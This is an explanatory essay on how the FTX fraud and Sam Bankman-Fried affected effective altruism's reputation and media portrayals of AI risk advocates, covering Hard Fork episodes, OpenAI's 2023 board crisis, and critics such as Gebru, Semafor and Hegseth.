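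The warnings seem to have become weaker as people passed them on. In 2021, one commenter asked leaders of the movement whether Bankman-Fried kept his word. They said that early Alameda had gone through a hard breakup and that those who left felt cheated, but nobody mentioned the poor financial controls.

A commenter from Lightcone said almost everyone he talked to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. Many asked for confidentiality because they feared retaliation. He thought the people promoting Bankman-Fried belonged mostly to a British part of the movement that he rarely dealt with, which may be why the warnings and the praise circulated separately for so long. Lightcone took FTX's money anyway. He defended this by saying that it left more of other donors' money for other projects and that he expected FTX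 to interfere less.

In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had known of concerns about Bankman-Fried by 2019. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told Alter that MacAskill had sided with Bankman-Fried in a 2018 conversation with Tara Mac Aulay, an Alameda co-founder. Bouscal was close to Mac Aulay and had heard about the conversation from her.

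MacAskill first responded publicly on November 11, 2022, writing on Twitter that if FTX's leaders had committed fraud, they had abandoned the movement's principles. He acknowledged that Bankman-Fried had gained goodwill from ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and added, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while a law firm, Mintz, investigated the matter for Effective Ventures. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud, but Effective Ventures published only a summary of the findings.

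MacAskill spoke at greater length in 2024, on podcasts with Sam Harris and Spencer Greenberg. He said the fraud had shocked him. Drawing on research into white-collar crime, he argued that Bankman-Fried had more likely acted out of overconfidence than because he had carefully calculated that stealing would do more good.

MacAskill plausibly did not know about the theft. FTX did not exist when the Alameda staff walked out in 2018, and even Bankman-Fried's harshest critics on the forum had not predicted the theft. MacAskill's judgment of Bankman-Fried's character is harder to defend. TIME says he had learned of the concerns before March 2022, when he texted Elon Musk to suggest that Bankman-Fried might help him buy Twitter. When Musk asked if he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" He was advising the Future Fund at the time, so he had a strong interest in believing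 that.

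## Did the scandal change how AI risk advocates were described?

The scandal gave journalists a new way to explain AI risk advocates, the people who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many connected the advocates to the scandal in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. Hard Fork's episode notes from those weeks do not make this connection. Newton made it in a column, but partly to defend effective altruism's ordinary members.

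### Newton's column on OpenAI's board

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its job was to see that the company's AI benefited humanity, even at investors' expense. On November 17, it removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 95% of employees threatened to quit, and within five days he had his job back. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement.

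Newton's Platformer column, *OpenAI's alignment problem*, came out on the Monday, before anyone knew how the dispute would end. He wrote that the movement's reputation had "cratered" along with Bankman-Fried's fortunes. He thought effective altruism can create harmful incentives when taken as far as Bankman-Fried took it. But he said rank-and-file members mainly wanted to bring some rigor to philanthropy, which too often just flatters donors. He added that they had paid for research on the long-term consequences of AI before large language models were widely available, "and the thing is, they were right".

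Newton's evidence was how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3, though he noted that safety researchers themselves thought progress might stall. The improvement supports the claim that effective altruists picked an important subject early, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Newton also separated Bankman-Fried from other effective altruists a little too sharply. Ordinary members had no part in the fraud, but the movement had advised many of them to earn to give, and its careers organization had presented Bankman-Fried as a model.

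Newton was harsher about the board, which in his view "got almost everything wrong". He thought it had explained itself badly, picked a fight it could not win with a popular chief executive, and put the whole company at risk. But he also thought the directors had good reason to be concerned about how companies were building AI. OpenAI was supposed to develop AI cautiously, yet Altman was seeking billions of dollars for a separate chip company that might speed up AI considerably. Newton also complained that the weekend's events had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks", which he blamed on the firing, not on FTX.

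### How Hard Fork introduced people who warned about AI

Newton and Roose had been interviewing people from this world for months. On May 26, 2023, their guest was Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. The New York Times' episode notes for *The Surgeon General's Social Media Warning + A.I.'s Existential Risks* (2023) describe her as "an A.I. researcher" who would explain how AI could lead to a "doomsday scenario". They name her employer but don't mention its connection to effective altruism.

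Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared on Hard Fork in July 2023. The New York Times' *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023) described him as worried about AI "since before it was cool" and his company as a "safety-focused A.I. start-up". The episode notes mention neither effective altruism nor FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic. Roose had spent several weeks at the company's headquarters, and wrote in an article quoted by Willison (2023) that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there. He compared himself to a food writer sent to a trendy restaurant where the kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning, a joke that makes Anthropic's staff look odd but sincere.

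In September 2023, Newton moderated a panel with Cotra and Toner at the Code Conference, a technology industry event. New York Magazine released the panel as *AI Ethics at Code 2023* (2023). Newton asked Toner whether she would really use the board's power to stop OpenAI from building more advanced AI. She demurred, and he later admitted that he had worded the question badly. Less than two months after the panel, Toner and three other directors fired Altman.

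MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Hard Fork* reproduces a year of the publisher's notes, including those for that autumn's episodes. On November 10 the hosts discussed Bankman-Fried's conviction as a story about crypto, asking how much damage the industry had done. Four episodes between November 18 and December 1 covered OpenAI's board, and their notes mention neither effective altruism nor FTX. The last of the four also covered a guilty plea by Binance, with Yaffe-Bellany as the guest, and the notes present the two stories as unrelated. The notes are too brief to show whether the hosts discussed the directors' ties on air.

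The notes are more critical of people who wanted faster AI development. In October 2023, after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto against limits on technology, the hosts asked, "Is he OK?!" In December they covered a "curious new subculture" whose members wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that hurt humanity. By contrast, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and warned about its "reckless culture", the June 2024 notes called him a whistle-blower and said he had risked almost $2 million in equity to speak out.

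### The case for "AI realism"

In *Introducing Machine Gods* (October 2026), Newton and Roose explained their approach to their new show. They thought public debate had swung between skeptics, such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, who believe flaws in language models will keep them far from superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to push the technology forward as fast as it can. They suspected both groups of self-interest, because an academic who has spent a career on other approaches to AI may resent the success of language models, and an investor in AI companies has obvious reasons to dislike regulation.

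The hosts promise to take warnings from lab employees seriously because the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time", and they do not count AI risk advocates as one of the two extremes. They object to journalism that offers only alarm. Many people already feel that AI is reducing their power over their own lives, and the hosts think constant panic makes that worse. They therefore plan to cover useful inventions and advances in mathematics as well, and they insist that neither disaster nor utopia is inevitable.

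Newton and Roose do not ask what the people giving the warnings might gain by giving them. Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger partly because it makes their products sound powerful. That explanation fits a chief executive better than an employee who quits, and Kokotajlo stood to lose a great deal of money by speaking out. But the hosts could have asked the same question about everyone.

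Newton also has a personal interest because his fiancé works at Anthropic, which he disclosed at the top of his farewell column. Anthropic benefits when journalists take safety seriously, since it presents itself as the careful company. Newton had already written sympathetically about AI safety in his 2023 column, which carries no such disclosure. Readers can take the relationship into account, but it does not make his arguments wrong.

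### Criticism of effective altruism's role in AI

Some writers welcomed the damage to effective altruism. In the week FTX collapsed, The New Republic observed that people were beginning to question the philosophy and suggested this was a bright spot.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who says Google fired her in 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models, wrote the best-known attack on effective altruism's role in AI. Wired published her essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She noted that the movement was under scrutiny because of Bankman-Fried, but said that people had written less about its influence on AI research. She argued that rich donors had come to believe that artificial general intelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, and that they had therefore funded companies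 such as OpenAI and Anthropic to build it safely, setting off a race to produce ever larger models. She said those models were already doing harm by spreading hateful text and disinformation, while talk of a future apocalypse drew money and talent away from more modest systems that would help people.

FTX's investment in Anthropic supports Gebru's case, since money from the movement's most famous donor helped build a leading AI company. However, OpenAI's biggest backer was Microsoft, which had commercial reasons to invest in AI regardless of the movement's philosophy. The movement's donors also funded theoretical research and student programs that produced no models. Many AI risk advocates share Gebru's objection to the AI race, although they fear different consequences.

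Gebru's criticism did not depend on the fraud. In a later conversation, published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said her main interest was the "eugenics angle" of the movement to build AGI. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an equally hostile tweet from her about longtermism, but argues that researchers like Gebru ought to be natural allies because both groups worry about a few companies controlling a powerful technology with little oversight.

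Molly White made a related argument about distraction in a passage quoted in *Effective obfuscation*. She wrote that effective altruists and accelerationists both assume superhuman AI will arrive soon, which makes it easy to overlook underpaid workers, biased algorithms and artists losing their rights. Her argument is about attention, so it does not depend on whether Bankman-Fried was honest.

Other critics put more emphasis on Bankman-Fried. GISME's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, an essay on a Georgetown University site, describes longtermism as a rhetorical device that lets tech billionaires spend money on "pet projects" and call it concern for humanity. It compares the $80 million Open Philanthropy gave to work on AI risk in 2021 with the $30 million it gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, which is a bit unfair because one is a whole field and the other is a single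 charity. McBain's (2023) *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* starts from the advice that led him into finance. The New Statesman first ran the article in September 2023 and republished it when the jury convicted him, asking whether the philosophy would survive.

### OpenAI's board and the comparison with FTX

OpenAI fired Sam Altman soon after Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction, which invited comparison. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, noted that a celebrated startup run by a man named Sam had blown up for the second November in a row. He called this a funny coincidence, but said effective altruism connected the two companies. At FTX, he wrote, the high-minded talk had been a cover for robbing people. He found OpenAI more complicated and admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis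 there, but he expected the affair to make effective altruism less popular.

Bloomberg, The Wall Street Journal and Semafor all mentioned Bankman-Fried when explaining effective altruism's part in the dispute. The Journal called the firing another blow to the movement, just weeks after his conviction. Semafor was the most critical, arguing that effective altruists had a "strange detachment from practical expertise". It said three of the six directors had deep ties to the movement.

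The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to Semafor the next day in his newsletter, Obsolete. He wrote in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that only Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Semafor's evidence for the third director, Adam D'Angelo, was that he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company and had similar worries about AI. None of the longtime effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Lovely also found 87 mentions of Toner on the movement's forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. The count is crude, but it suggests that Semafor exaggerated.

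Lovely also objected to Semafor's argument about inexperience because two of the four people who fired Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had co-founded multibillion-dollar companies. Blaming the other two would mean that they had somehow made experienced executives incompetent. He also noted that Semafor had not disclosed its own connection to Bankman-Fried in the article. Bankman-Fried had once been its largest outside investor, contributing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before launch. Yet the article did mention that he had backed a prediction market popular with effective altruists.

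Obsolete defended the movement only in part. Lovely dismissed OpenAI's earlier statement that none of its directors were effective altruists, and he thought the movement trusted heroic individuals too much and institutions too little. But he pointed out that the FTX and OpenAI cases were almost opposites, since nobody at FTX could restrain Bankman-Fried, whereas OpenAI's board existed to restrain Altman and had tried to. Critics thus blamed effective altruism for failing to control Bankman-Fried and later for trying to control Altman.

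Later evidence also weakens the theory that effective altruists staged a takeover to slow AI down. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said within days that the board had not fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the firing and traced it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

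### From fraud to "cult"

Andreessen had called AI risk a cult in June 2023, five months before the firing. He compared its believers to California's famous apocalyptic sects and said that some experts were paid to be alarmed. Roberts used similar language about Sutskever, citing a report in The Atlantic that he had led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burned a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI. Roberts conceded that it was unclear whether Sutskever was an effective altruist. The chant also celebrated the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so it is weak evidence that people who fear the technology behave like a cult.

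Critics were still using the word in 2026. The comparison has some merit because many AI risk advocates know each other, share a vocabulary and depend on the same few donors. But effective altruists argue about these questions in public, often bitterly, and many people outside the movement share their fear of AI. Obsolete pointed out that Alan Turing, who was not an effective altruist, worried about superintelligent machines.

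By 2026, critics could use the movement's name as an accusation. In February of that year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to episode notes for The New York Times' *Hard Fork*, President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk". Hegseth accused Anthropic of cloaking itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism. His complaint was about the company's refusal to accept his terms and had nothing to do with the stolen FTX deposits. Anthropic had already distanced itself somewhat from the label. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated, although her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy.

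Hard Fork covered the Pentagon dispute in several episodes. According to the notes for March 1, the question was whether the dispute was a "political vendetta" or whether OpenAI had agreed to substantively different terms. The notes do not mention effective altruism. By May, in *A.I. Safety Is So Back + Mythos Mayhem with Nikesh Arora*, the hosts were discussing why the Trump administration seemed to be changing its position on AI safety.

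### How much was due to FTX

The scandal's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Until then, most people had never heard of AI risk advocates, so they had no opinion for the scandal to change. Newton credits Roose's Bing conversation with bringing the subject into the mainstream, but it also drew a fair amount of ridicule from commentators who refused to believe that anything important was happening with language models. AI risk advocates would have met that disbelief even if FTX had never existed.

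The limited evidence about the public suggests a small effect. In spring 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, found that fewer than one in ten American adults had heard of effective altruism, so few people had a good opinion of it that the scandal could damage. More than a year after the collapse, two people who disagreed about how much FTX still mattered searched Twitter for the movement's name. One found no reference to FTX until the 36th post, after criticism from accelerationists and complaints about the movement's lack of diversity and the strangeness of worrying about AI. The other sorted by date and found three references in the first ten posts. The results depended heavily on how the posts were sorted, so they show little about FTX's effect.

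The damage was clearer among people who already knew the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in December 2022 and found them still fairly satisfied with the community, but less so than before the collapse. About three in ten had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures, with good reason, given what some of those leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried. The scandal discredited effective altruism mainly with its own members and with journalists.

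The scandal also made the label "effective altruist" more useful to critics. It had once suggested an earnest person who gave to malaria charities, and after November 2022 it could suggest a fraud. But Gebru, Andreessen and Hegseth had their own reasons for disliking AI safety, and they disagreed with each other about almost everything else. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase was angry that a possible "EA, decel, AI safety coup" had destroyed $80 billion of value. He would presumably have been just as angry if Bankman-Fried had still been a respected philanthropist.

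Bankman-Fried's crimes are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, which depends on how capable the systems become and whether anyone can control them. The scandal matters indirectly to people who cannot judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to trust. MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried and was badly wrong, which is a reason to give his judgment somewhat less weight on other subjects. But he was never the only person warning about AI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, signed a public statement that it posed a risk of human extinction, as did Altman.
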